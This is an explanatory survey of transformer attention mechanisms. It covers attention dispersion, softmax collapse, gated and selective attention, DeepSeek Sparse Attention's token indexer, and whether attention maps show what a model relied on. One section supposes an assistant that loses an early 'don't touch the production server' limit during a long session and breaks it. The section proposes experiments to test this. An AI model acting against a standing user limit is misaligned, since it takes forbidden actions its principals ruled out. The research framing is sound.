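The score gap a head needs to stay focused grows only logarithmically with context length, but many heads have a small gap. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B and found an average spread of 5.7 between a head's highest and lowest scores. With that spread, the top token would get only about 7% of the weight even if all the others had the lowest score. The largest spread they found in that model was 14.8, which in the same ideal case would give one token 96% of the weight among 100,000. So the theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, but some heads could in principle stay focused at lengths that models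 already handle.

Treating competing tokens as equal is also a simplification. A token that scores 5 below the best match gets less than a hundredth of that match's weight, so close competitors take far more weight from the relevant token than ordinary filler does. Even when the relevant token gets a small weight, a later layer might still recover its contribution if the competitors' value vectors are short or roughly cancel out.

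One fix is to widen the gaps between scores. The hidden states that feed a head usually have a controlled size, so this mostly requires larger numbers in the query and key matrices. Veličković and colleagues warn that larger numbers encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the top score. Another option is to divide the scores by a number below one, called the temperature, which widens every gap. At a temperature of zero, the head would read only its top-scoring token, so a wrong ranking would leave it with nothing relevant. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature to the input while the model runs, which they call an ad hoc measure. Letting the head read only a chosen subset of the tokens would reduce *n*.

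### When one input takes all the weight

Softmax can also be too sharp. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify whether every number in a list was positive. The training numbers were mostly between −2 and 2. When a test list contained a much larger number, such as 70, the attention layer put nearly all its weight on that number, and the model classified the list as all positive even when it contained negative numbers.

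The models could still classify the individual numbers in such lists correctly, so they had the information they needed, but attention didn't select it. Models built only from attention layers failed in the same way, which suggests that attention caused the failure.

Naim and colleagues give a lower bound on the top token's weight that is the dispersion formula in another form. Weights spread out when the score gap is small relative to the number of competing tokens, and concentrate on one token when the gap is large. For a handful of tokens, a gap of about 4 brings the top weight close to 1, as the paper suggests, but for 40 tokens the formula guarantees only 0.58. The number 70 has such a strong effect because these models represent each number as a fixed vector multiplied by that number, so a very large number can produce a very large score.

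Language models don't normally represent numbers this way, so the result is hard to apply to them. Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the task, and the resulting model handled large numbers but still failed on lists longer than those it was trained on. Softmax collapse is therefore a risk with unfamiliar inputs, but training can prevent it in at least some cases.

Their remedy replaces the exponential in softmax with

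(1 + b|x|)^(sgn(x) · n)

Here *x* is the score, sgn(*x*) is its sign, and the model learns *b* and *n* (*n* is not the number of tokens here). With *b* = 1 and *n* = 2, a score of 10 becomes 121, whereas the exponential makes it 22,026. Models with this function did better on the list task and on several language benchmarks. But a slower-growing function should make dispersion worse because, for fixed *b* and *n*, the score a token needs to stand out grows with a power of the number of competing tokens instead of the logarithm of that number.

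### Gated attention

A gate lets a head produce almost no output without a sink. Qiu and colleagues proposed such a gate in 2025. It computes

σ(xW) ⊙ Attention(Q, K, V)

where *x* is the current token's hidden state, *W* is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attention weights still sum to one, but if the gate's entries are near zero, so is the output.

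According to Rizwan and colleagues' summary of that work, the gate cut average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. A single gate shared by all heads cut it only to 30.1%, which makes sense if different heads need their output suppressed at different tokens. On RULER, a benchmark that hides varying numbers and types of facts in long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7 at 128,000 tokens.

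A head loses little by attending to a sink when nothing in the context is relevant, so the gate may help for reasons other than freeing attention from the sink. Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, describe the sink as a loss of reading capacity. The gate also acts after the weighted average, so it can silence a head that has averaged 100,000 tokens, but it can't recover the relevant token from that average.

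Rizwan and colleagues tried the gate in their own small models and saw no clear effect. The sink fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The gates had barely learned to close. Their average value was 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in the large model, so this was a very weak test of the method.

### Selective Attention

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, let tokens reduce the attention that later tokens pay to earlier ones. The formula subtracts a matrix of penalties, *F*, from the scores:

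softmax(QKᵀ / √d − F) V

To build *F*, the method reuses the scores of one existing head, so it adds no parameters. It sets negative scores to zero, which means that a token can only lower the attention to another token and never raise it. No token can mask itself or the first token, so the usual sink remains available. The penalty on token *j* when token *i* reads it is the sum of what all the tokens before *i* have assigned to it:

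Fᵢⱼ = Σ Sₖⱼ, for all k < i

where *S* holds the adjusted scores.

Suppose a text gives Anna's code as 7 and later as 9, and a query scores both digits equally. Without a penalty, each digit gets half the weight. If the later sentence has put a penalty of 4 on the 7, the 9 gets 98%. Leviathan and colleagues tested transformers on a similar task, in which the input assigns values to variables, sometimes more than once, and the model must give the latest value of one of them. A transformer with Selective Attention easily learned a general solution, but a standard one didn't.

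Masking also counters dispersion. A token that scores 5 above each of 999 others has a weight of 0.13, but if the head fully masks 900 of the others, the weight rises to 0.60. In language modelling, standard transformers needed about twice as many heads and attention parameters to match those with Selective Attention. Gains on standard question sets were all under 2 percentage points.

The method can also save memory, because the model can delete heavily masked tokens. With ordinary training, the models needed 5, 7 and 8 times less attention memory at contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The paper's abstract reports larger savings of 16, 25 and 47 times, but these require an extra training term that rewards masking. All of these savings were measured with predictions allowed to become as poor as the standard model's. When the models kept their improvement in quality, the savings with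 ordinary training fell to 3, 4 and 4 times.

Penalties only accumulate, so a layer can't undo them. If the user later asks what Anna's code used to be, a layer that has masked the 7 can't attend to it again, although another layer may still be able to. Leviathan and colleagues tested contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, which leave less room than a book-length text for a masked token to be needed later.

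### What is untested at a million tokens

Moonshot AI advertises a context of one million tokens for Kimi K3. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of separate keys and values for every token. The other 24 use gated softmax attention. Rizwan and colleagues (September 2026) point out that Moonshot reports benchmark scores at this length but no measurements of the attention sink, and that the published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. They found no evidence on whether the gate still suppresses the sink at a million tokens, or whether the model uses facts equally well wherever they appear in the context.

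Their own experiments don't fill the gap, since they reach only 768 tokens. They plan to measure Kimi K3 at seven lengths up to a million tokens, and have set their criteria in advance. They will consider the sink fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length, and not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length.

Dispersion could make that test too easy to pass. In their ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, even though the preference for that token grew stronger, from about 30 times an even share to 97 times. At a million tokens, its share could drop below 5% even if the gate did nothing. They also plan to run an ungated softmax model for comparison, which should help separate the effect of the gate from that of length.

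## What changes when the model reads only a selected part of the context?

Full attention takes a lot of computation because each head scores every token against itself and all earlier tokens. A context of *n* tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 scores per head, or about 8.6 billion for 131,072 tokens, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. Sparse attention avoids most of this work by letting each token attend to only a chosen subset of the context. Tokens outside the subset get a weight of exactly zero, whereas ordinary softmax gives even irrelevant tokens a small weight.

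The simplest designs fix in advance which tokens the model reads, such as the most recent few thousand. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, call such patterns "content-blind", and they can make a model much worse at finding facts in long contexts. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI, reports a test in which the team restricted every second layer of the smaller GLM-9B to a window of 4,096 tokens. The smaller model's score on the fact-finding benchmark RULER at 128,000 tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5, and further training raised it only to 44.9. Newer designs therefore learn which tokens to read.

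### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the most widely used of these designs, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Before a layer computes attention, a small extra component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a score:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

Here *t* is the current token and *s* is an earlier one. The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Each head *j* computes a query qₜⱼ from the hidden state of *t*, and all heads share one key kₛ for each earlier token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weight wₜⱼ, also computed from *t*, sets how much head *j* counts.

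Suppose two indexer heads have weights 1 and 0.5. One earlier token has dot products of 3 and −4 with their queries, and another has 1 and 2. ReLU changes the −4 to 0, so the first token scores 3 and the second scores 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Without ReLU, the first token would score 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, because its mismatch with the second head would cancel most of its match with the first head. DeepSeek chose ReLU for speed rather than for this property.

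The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention over them, using its usual queries and keys. In a context of 131,072 tokens, that is about 1.6%. This also reduces dispersion, because each head spreads its weight over far fewer tokens. The index scores aren't used again, so the token ranked first has no advantage over the one ranked 2,048th. All the attention heads in a layer share one selection, but each layer makes a new selection for each token. Omitted tokens stay in memory and can still be selected later.

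### Learning to imitate full attention

DeepSeek started from a finished full-attention model and added the indexer in two stages. In the first, it froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens. For each token, it added up the attention weights from all the heads in a layer and divided by the total, which gave a target distribution pₜ over the earlier tokens. The indexer learned to minimise

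L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained everything for another 944 billion tokens. The main model learned from next-token prediction, while the indexer still learned only from the attention weights.

The indexer therefore gets no direct signal about whether the model's answers are right. It learns to rank tokens from the attention weights of the model it copies, so it also learns that model's mistakes. If the model's heads rarely attended to an instruction, the indexer learns to rank it low, and the top-k cut can reduce its small weight to zero. The training target also leaves out the value vectors, so a sink token that contributes almost nothing can rank high, while a token with a small weight and a long value vector may miss the cut.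 In the second stage, the indexer's loss covers only the tokens it selected, so it gets no direct error signal when it leaves out a useful one.

A perfect imitator would keep any token that received a large share of one head's weight. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 128 attention heads per layer (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-layer Indexer*). A token that gets more than one-sixteenth of one head's weight therefore has more than 1/2,048 of the layer's total. Fewer than 2,048 tokens can have that much, so it would rank in the top 2,048 and be kept. Longer passages have no such guarantee. If one head spread its weight evenly over a 20-token instruction, each token would get a twentieth, which is below that threshold, and tokens given more weight by the other heads could in principle crowd out all twenty.

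### Which models use it

Yin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LiteTopK*, list DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4, the GLM-5 family, Tencent's Hy-4-Preview, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 as models built on DSA, though their implementations differ. Zan and colleagues, who developed the LongCat version, reserve part of the selection for the first and most recent tokens and let the indexer fill the rest.

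*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines selection with compression. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer picks 512 or 1,024 of these entries, as *StreamIndex* (2026) notes. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Both kinds also read a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries, and 20 layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read them all, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At a million tokens, its selecting layers read about 0.2% of their compressed entries.

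In nearly half of V4-Flash's layers, an early passage can lose detail but can't drop out altogether. A 20-token instruction might be blended with 108 other tokens into a single entry. The model computes the blend from the tokens and their positions, without the later query, so what it preserves can't depend on what the passage will be needed for.

### Comparisons with full attention

DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus, its full-attention predecessor, and saw no substantial loss on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. It also did better on Fiction.liveBench, another long-context test, and ChatbotArena users rated the two models similarly. But the sparse model was trained on an additional 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a loss caused by the selection.

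The GLM-5 team needed only 20 billion tokens to adapt its model. It reports these scores at 128,000 tokens, before any chat training:

| Test | Full attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several hidden facts (MQ-NIAH) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several values for one item (MV-NIAH) | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

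The only lower score is on the test that requires combining information from different places, where missing one piece can make the answer wrong. But a gap of 3.3 points on one benchmark could easily be noise.

A smaller experiment in the same report comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. When the team trained only the indexer of GLM-4.7-Flash and froze the rest of the model, its RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4. Training both together on 150 billion tokens brought the score back to within 0.35 points of the original. So a model that learned with full attention performs worse when an indexer trained to imitate that attention picks its tokens, but further training can recover most of the loss.

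*GLM-5* calls DSA "lossless by construction" because the indexer can reach any token, however far back it is. This is true of the tokens available for selection, but each selection still discards all but the top 2,048 tokens. The paper also concludes that 90% of attention entries in long contexts are redundant. The benchmarks support this for the kinds of task they contain, most of which require specific information from the text.

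### How far neighbouring layers agree

The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work also grows with the square of the length, though it uses less compute than full attention. In measurements by Zan and colleagues, it took 26% of a layer's attention time at 4,000 tokens and 90% at a million. Park and Hwu (2026), in *AttentionIndex*, found that choosing tokens took 53% to 58% of the time that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 needed to read a million-token prompt. Developers have therefore looked for ways to run the indexer less often, most obviously by letting several layers share a selection.

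Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *IndexCache* that adjacent layers share 70% to 100% of their chosen tokens. Dilbaz and colleagues found much less agreement on a set of government reports. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that two layers both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose, and found about 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 in GLM-5. If two layers choose the same number of tokens and have Jaccard overlap *J*, they share 2J/(1 + J) of their chosen tokens, which gives 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% for GLM-5. Two random choices of 2,048 tokens from 131,072 would share only 1.6%, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance. But Dilbaz and colleagues overstate this agreement when they write that adjacent layers select "nearly the same tokens", since by their own figures about 840 of the 2,048 tokens differ in DeepSeek-V3.2 and about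 1,200 in GLM-5.

These differences matter in some layers. Bai and colleagues kept the indexer in every fourth layer of a 30-billion-parameter model and had the other layers reuse the most recent selection. The average score on five long-context benchmarks fell from 50.2 to 43.0. When they kept the same number of indexers but searched for the best layers to keep them in, the average was 49.9. Training the model to share selections closed nearly all of the gap, even with evenly spaced indexers. GLM-5.2 already uses one indexer for every four layers, so a passage that an indexer leaves out is left out of four layers in a row.

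Dilbaz and colleagues kept only one in sixteen of GLM-5's indexers, which select what the model reads, and its accuracy at finding hidden facts dropped from 100% to zero. They then retrained only the indexers, about 0.5% of the parameters, and accuracy returned to 100%. Because only the selection had changed, this is good evidence that poor selection alone can stop a model from using a fact in its context.

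Neighbouring tokens also tend to select many of the same earlier tokens. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADIndex*, examined groups of 16 consecutive tokens in contexts of about 128,000 tokens. With no overlap in their selections, each group would have covered 32,768 earlier tokens. The largest number any group covered ranged from 4,486 in one layer to 22,688 in another. Even in the layer with the higher figure, every group left more than four-fifths of the context unread. If one token misses a passage, the next few have a good chance of missing it too.

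Other shortcuts also cause errors. HISA picks blocks of neighbouring tokens by their average key, then runs the indexer only inside those blocks. Park and Hwu found that it recovered 84% of the full indexer's choices in GLM-5.3 at 16,000 tokens but only 42% at 256,000. It can miss a few important tokens in an otherwise irrelevant block because the block's average scores low. Still, a model can miss some tokens and score about as well on benchmarks. *SPIN* (2026) tests a different shortcut on the two DeepSeek-V4 models. When the target was to skip 20% to 50% of the blocks, scores on LongBench-v2, a set of 503 questions about long texts, changed by at most 2.6% in relative terms.

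### Could selection drop an early limit?

Suppose a developer begins a long session with "don't touch the production server". A hundred thousand tokens later, the assistant is writing a command to free up disk space. Its queries are probably about disks and file names, and the tokens of the early sentence are ranked against thousands of others on those topics. If they aren't in the top 2,048, the layer computes its output without them.

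An early position alone doesn't make a fact hard to find. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a fact in a long text and then ask for it, DeepSeek-V3.2 is close to perfect at every depth, including the very start, up to 128,000 tokens. *MISA* (2026) and *HISA* (2026) both report this, and also that choosing whole blocks instead of tokens loses facts in the middle of the text. But the question in such a test resembles the hidden fact, which helps an indexer find it, whereas a request to free up disk space doesn't resemble a sentence about the production server.

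The limit could still affect the decision in other ways. Each of the first 2,048 tokens can attend to every token before it, because the selection has room for them all. If the limit appears early, the tokens soon after it can store information about it in their hidden states, where later tokens can read it. The assistant may also restate the limit in a plan, which gives the indexer a more recent copy to select. And the indexer needs to select the limit only at the layers and tokens where it affects the decision. None of this is guaranteed, and a model with full attention might also fail to use the limit.

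The question appears to be untested. A literature search in October 2026 found needle tests but none with a standing limit. The closest result on following instructions comes from Bai and colleagues. The configuration that cut their model's RULER score from 87.9 to 68.8 only lowered its IFBench score from 58.4 to 58.0. IFBench tests how well models follow precise instructions, but they count it as a general benchmark, not a long-context one, and an indexer leaves nothing out of a prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens.

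A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one with full attention and one with DSA, after the same additional training. Each prompt would begin by briefly stating a limit, continue with between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens of ordinary work, and end with a task whose most obvious solution breaks the limit. The researchers would count how often each version breaks it. In a second set of prompts, they would ask what the limit was, to check that the model can still find it when asked about it directly.

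They would also record whether the selection at each layer included the limit's tokens while the model wrote the step that broke the limit. Then they would rerun the failures with those tokens forced into the selection in place of the lowest-ranked ones. As a control, they would do the same with a random passage of the same length. If forcing in the limit's tokens prevented the violations and forcing in the random passage did not, the selection had caused them. If the full-attention version broke the limit just as often, replacing the indexer would be unlikely to help.

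## Do attention weights show what a model relied on?

Researchers often plot attention weights as a map, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colours. People may read the dark words as the model's reasons for its answer. In two 2019 papers, researchers disagreed about whether that reading is justified. They used much simpler models than today's, but both sides found something that still holds.

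### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, mostly on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They first ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each word (the gradient), and the other on how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, agreement on film reviews was about 0.37 with the gradient ranking and 0.30 with the other. For posts about hockey and baseball, agreement was between 0.05 and 0.14.

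Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was", and the score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words indicate the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

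This is probably because the network processes the whole text in both directions before applying attention, so the hidden state at "was" can already contain information from "waste". In simpler networks that processed each word separately, agreement with the gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes attention. An average film review has 179 tokens, and the search had to preserve only one number, so its success was unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

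They ran four tests of their own. In the first, they gave every word the same weight. This barely hurt accuracy on two sets of news texts, so those tasks couldn't show whether attention was informative. In the second, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For some kinds of text the weights varied widely, even though nothing in the training was designed to make them differ. Some of the differences Jain and Wallace had found were therefore no larger than ordinary variation.

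The third test was a fairer version of the original attack. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though the second model's weights differed less from the first's than the ones Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that looks at each word without its context. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

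| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The last test is consistent with both papers. The original weights clearly pick out useful words, but a word can be useful for the task without being one the original model relied on. The adversarial model's recurrent layers could also have moved information from useful words to others before the attention step. The simple network can't do that, so it would perform poorly with the adversarial model's weights.

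By the end, they disagreed mainly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that attention weights could offer a plausible account of a prediction, but they too warned against treating that account as the only faithful one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies mostly used classifiers. A current language model has many layers of heads, so any single attention map shows a much smaller part of the computation.

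### Why a large weight may mean little

As attention sinks show, a token with a large attention weight adds little to the output if its value vector is short. Suppose one token gets 80% of the weight and has a value vector of length 0.1, while another gets 10% and has a value vector of length 4. The first contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the second contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

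Researchers can correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, an idea that *Order in the Court* (2021) traces to work by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) also multiplies by how much patching the head changes the model's prediction. Neither correction accounts for direction, so two tokens would both score highly even if their long value vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out.

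Later layers can also make a head's contribution irrelevant by not using it, counteracting it, or supplying the same information by another route. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) saw what looked like another route being used in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they stopped some heads from attending to a name, heads in later layers seemed to start attending to it instead. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

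A large weight on a word may also be misleading, because the hidden state at that word can contain information from earlier tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head apparently responds to a mismatch between countries, which readers couldn't infer from an attention map linking "Ivory" to "a". The test explains the weight, but it doesn't show whether the weight affected the model's answer.

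Some attention weights depend little on the particular text. For example, a head may attend from one word to another whenever the two appear together. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) therefore averages each head's attention over a large body of text and treats departures from that average as a sign that the model is using the current context.

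An input position that receives little attention can still affect a model's output. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number theory problem. Input positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. But patching, which tests how much each position affects the output, ranked position 31 first and didn't place position 11 in the top ten. Position 31 received less than 1% of the weight in the head the paper lists.

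Even so, the weights give some indication of which words were influential. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) identifies influential words by leaving out one word at a time. In Qwen-3.5-4B, these words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention across five benchmarks, while the other words received at most 0.75 times the average. But suppressing the words with the most attention worked poorly as a way to remove misleading influences. High attention narrowed down the candidates but didn't identify which words distorted the prediction.

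### Attention to the right word, and a wrong answer

In a very small model, the weights can help distinguish one kind of error from another. In *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, Pasqualetti and Guo (2026) developed a form of attention for physical hardware and trained ordinary softmax models for comparison. The models had to make a verb agree with its subject. In "The keys on the table are", the subject is "keys", and "table" is a distractor because it is singular.

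The models had one layer, one attention head and hidden states of 32 numbers, and were trained on 40,000 computer-generated sentences. Pasqualetti and Guo analysed five softmax runs that differed only in their random starting point, using 1,153 sentences in which the subject and distractor disagreed in number. For each run, they measured the gap between the verb's attention to the subject and its attention to the distractor.

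Four runs trained successfully, reaching at least 94% accuracy on these sentences. When these models answered wrongly, they still gave the subject more weight than the distractor, by 0.23 on average. The fifth run reached only 78% accuracy, and on its wrong answers it gave the distractor more weight than the subject, by 0.08 on average.

Nearly all of the hardware version's errors involved "fish" or "deer" as the subject, and the successful models' errors were similar. These words are the same in the singular and plural, so a model can attend to the subject and still lack the information to choose the right verb form. In most of the softmax errors where attention clearly favoured the subject, the two verb forms were also nearly tied. The weights thus suggest two different problems. The successful models probably lacked the information they needed, while the failed one often attended to the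 wrong noun.

But attention can favor the subject over the distractor without concentrating on the subject. Averaged over all five runs, the subject received 0.59 of the weight on correct answers and 0.23 on wrong ones. Even in the four successful runs, its average on wrong answers can't have exceeded about 0.29, so most of the weight went to words other than the subject and the distractor.

Pasqualetti and Guo did 50 softmax training runs in this configuration and 12 failed, but the gap they published for failed training comes from only one of those 12. They also didn't move the failed model's attention back to the subject to see whether its answers improved, so the misplaced attention may be a symptom of poor training as well as a cause of the errors. And because the model had only one head and one layer, no later head could replace or counteract what this one did. Later heads can do that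 in a large model, so the weights of a single head there are a much weaker guide to what the model relied on.

### Stronger evidence

Stronger evidence comes from patching and ablation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a form of patching called causal tracing, which tests which hidden states help a model produce a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers corrupt the building's name in the input, restore one hidden state at a time from an uncorrupted run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. A large recovery shows that the restored state carries information the model can use, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that state, which ablation tests.

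Ablation results depend heavily on the choice of control. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to tell correct from incorrect completions by their attention patterns, switches off up to 800 of the heads the classifier relied on, and compares the effect with switching off the same number of random heads. Matching the number may not be enough if the selected heads sit in layers where any damage badly hurts performance. Guo and colleagues therefore drew their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones in their test of outdated answers.

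When heads can replace each other, an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on the deleted head. If either of two heads can supply a fact, deleting one may change nothing, even though deleting both removes the fact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account would have to test every combination of components, which takes 2ⁿ runs for *n* components, or more than a million for twenty heads.

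None of these tests explains why a head attended to a token in the first place. Kamath and colleagues address that question by breaking the attention score into parts. They describe each hidden state as a sum of features, which are directions that usually have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The score then becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + remainder

The fᵢ are the features at the token doing the attending, and aᵢ is how strongly each is present. The gⱼ and bⱼ are the features and their strengths at the token it attends to. *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score, and the remainder includes fixed biases and whatever the features don't capture. A second calculation estimates how much each head contributed to carrying a feature from one token to another.

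One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The breakdown suggested that certain heads attended to "Sally" partly because it had the aunt-or-uncle feature. When they removed this feature from the score calculation in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads and left the copied values alone, the model gave generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Because they changed only how those heads scored "Sally", this is direct evidence that the answer depended on attention.

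Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when the colour was "red" instead. A map averaged over all heads could look much the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one where these heads compute their queries. Attention to "banana" moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

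These are selected examples from one model. The method explains a token's score, but the token's weight also depends on every competing score, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competitors by hand. In related work, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for small sets of features that pass between tokens and cause a head to attend, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also measures how much of the score its features leave unexplained.

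A good explanation of a head's behavior on one example may not describe the head in general. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, and they now think it helps the model repeat relevant content from the context more broadly. Another head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. When they tested every year from 1000 to 1999, it attended strongly only up to 1986, though it had looked as if it would do so for all of them.

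### How to read an attention map

Suppose an attention map shows that an assistant attended strongly to "don't touch the production server" while writing a command. The map shows only that certain heads gave those positions a large share of their weight. That is a good reason to test those heads, but the assistant might have written the same command without the instruction.

The assistant may have followed the instruction even if the attention map shows little weight on it. The instruction could have affected the response through a head that the map leaves out, or through a plan the assistant wrote earlier.

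An attention map alone can show where a head attended, and how that differs between prompts or from the head's usual pattern. To establish that the model relied on a passage, ignored it or answered because of it, researchers have to change the attention or what it copies, and test whether the answer changes more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere.

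## How does a model work out which task it has been given?

Given the prompt "hot, cold; big, small; fast,", a language model will usually answer "slow", even though the prompt never mentions opposites and the model's parameters don't change while it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its context. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, can't produce the answer alone, because there is no earlier "fast" with a word after it to copy. The model has to work out how the words in each pair are related and apply that relation to a new word.

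### Recognising a task and learning one

The examples in a prompt may only need to point the model to a task it already knows from training, which is called task recognition. If the model has to infer a new mapping from the examples, this is called task learning. Pan and colleagues separated the two in 2023 by changing the labels. For example, when film reviews are labelled "positive" or "negative", shuffling the labels removes the information about which reviews are positive, but the label words still reveal that the task is to judge sentiment. Replacing the labels with "0" and "1" removes that hint, so the model has to learn from the examples which number goes with which sentiment.

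Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind each ability, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and its dot product with the final hidden state gives that token's score. Researchers can therefore calculate which words a head's output promotes. Let *a* be a head's output at the last token, *u* the output vector of a label, and *P* the projection onto the space that the labels' output vectors span. The two scores are

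recognition = ‖P a‖

learning = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖P a‖

A head has a high recognition score if its output lies largely along the labels' directions, whichever label is right. It has a high learning score if its output favours the right label over the others.

They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model usually still gave a label, but more often the wrong one.

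Part of this result follows from how the heads were chosen. Removing the heads that contribute most to the labels' scores is bound to make the labels less likely, whether or not those heads identify the task. The random heads removed for comparison also don't seem to have come from the same layers as these heads.

Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. When they kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, removing the recognition heads had little effect. These results support the separation between the two kinds of head, but they also suggest that these recognition heads depend on familiar label words rather than identifying whichever labels the examples use.

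Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the new text to be classified. Induction heads overlapped mostly with the recognition heads.

### A task in a single vector

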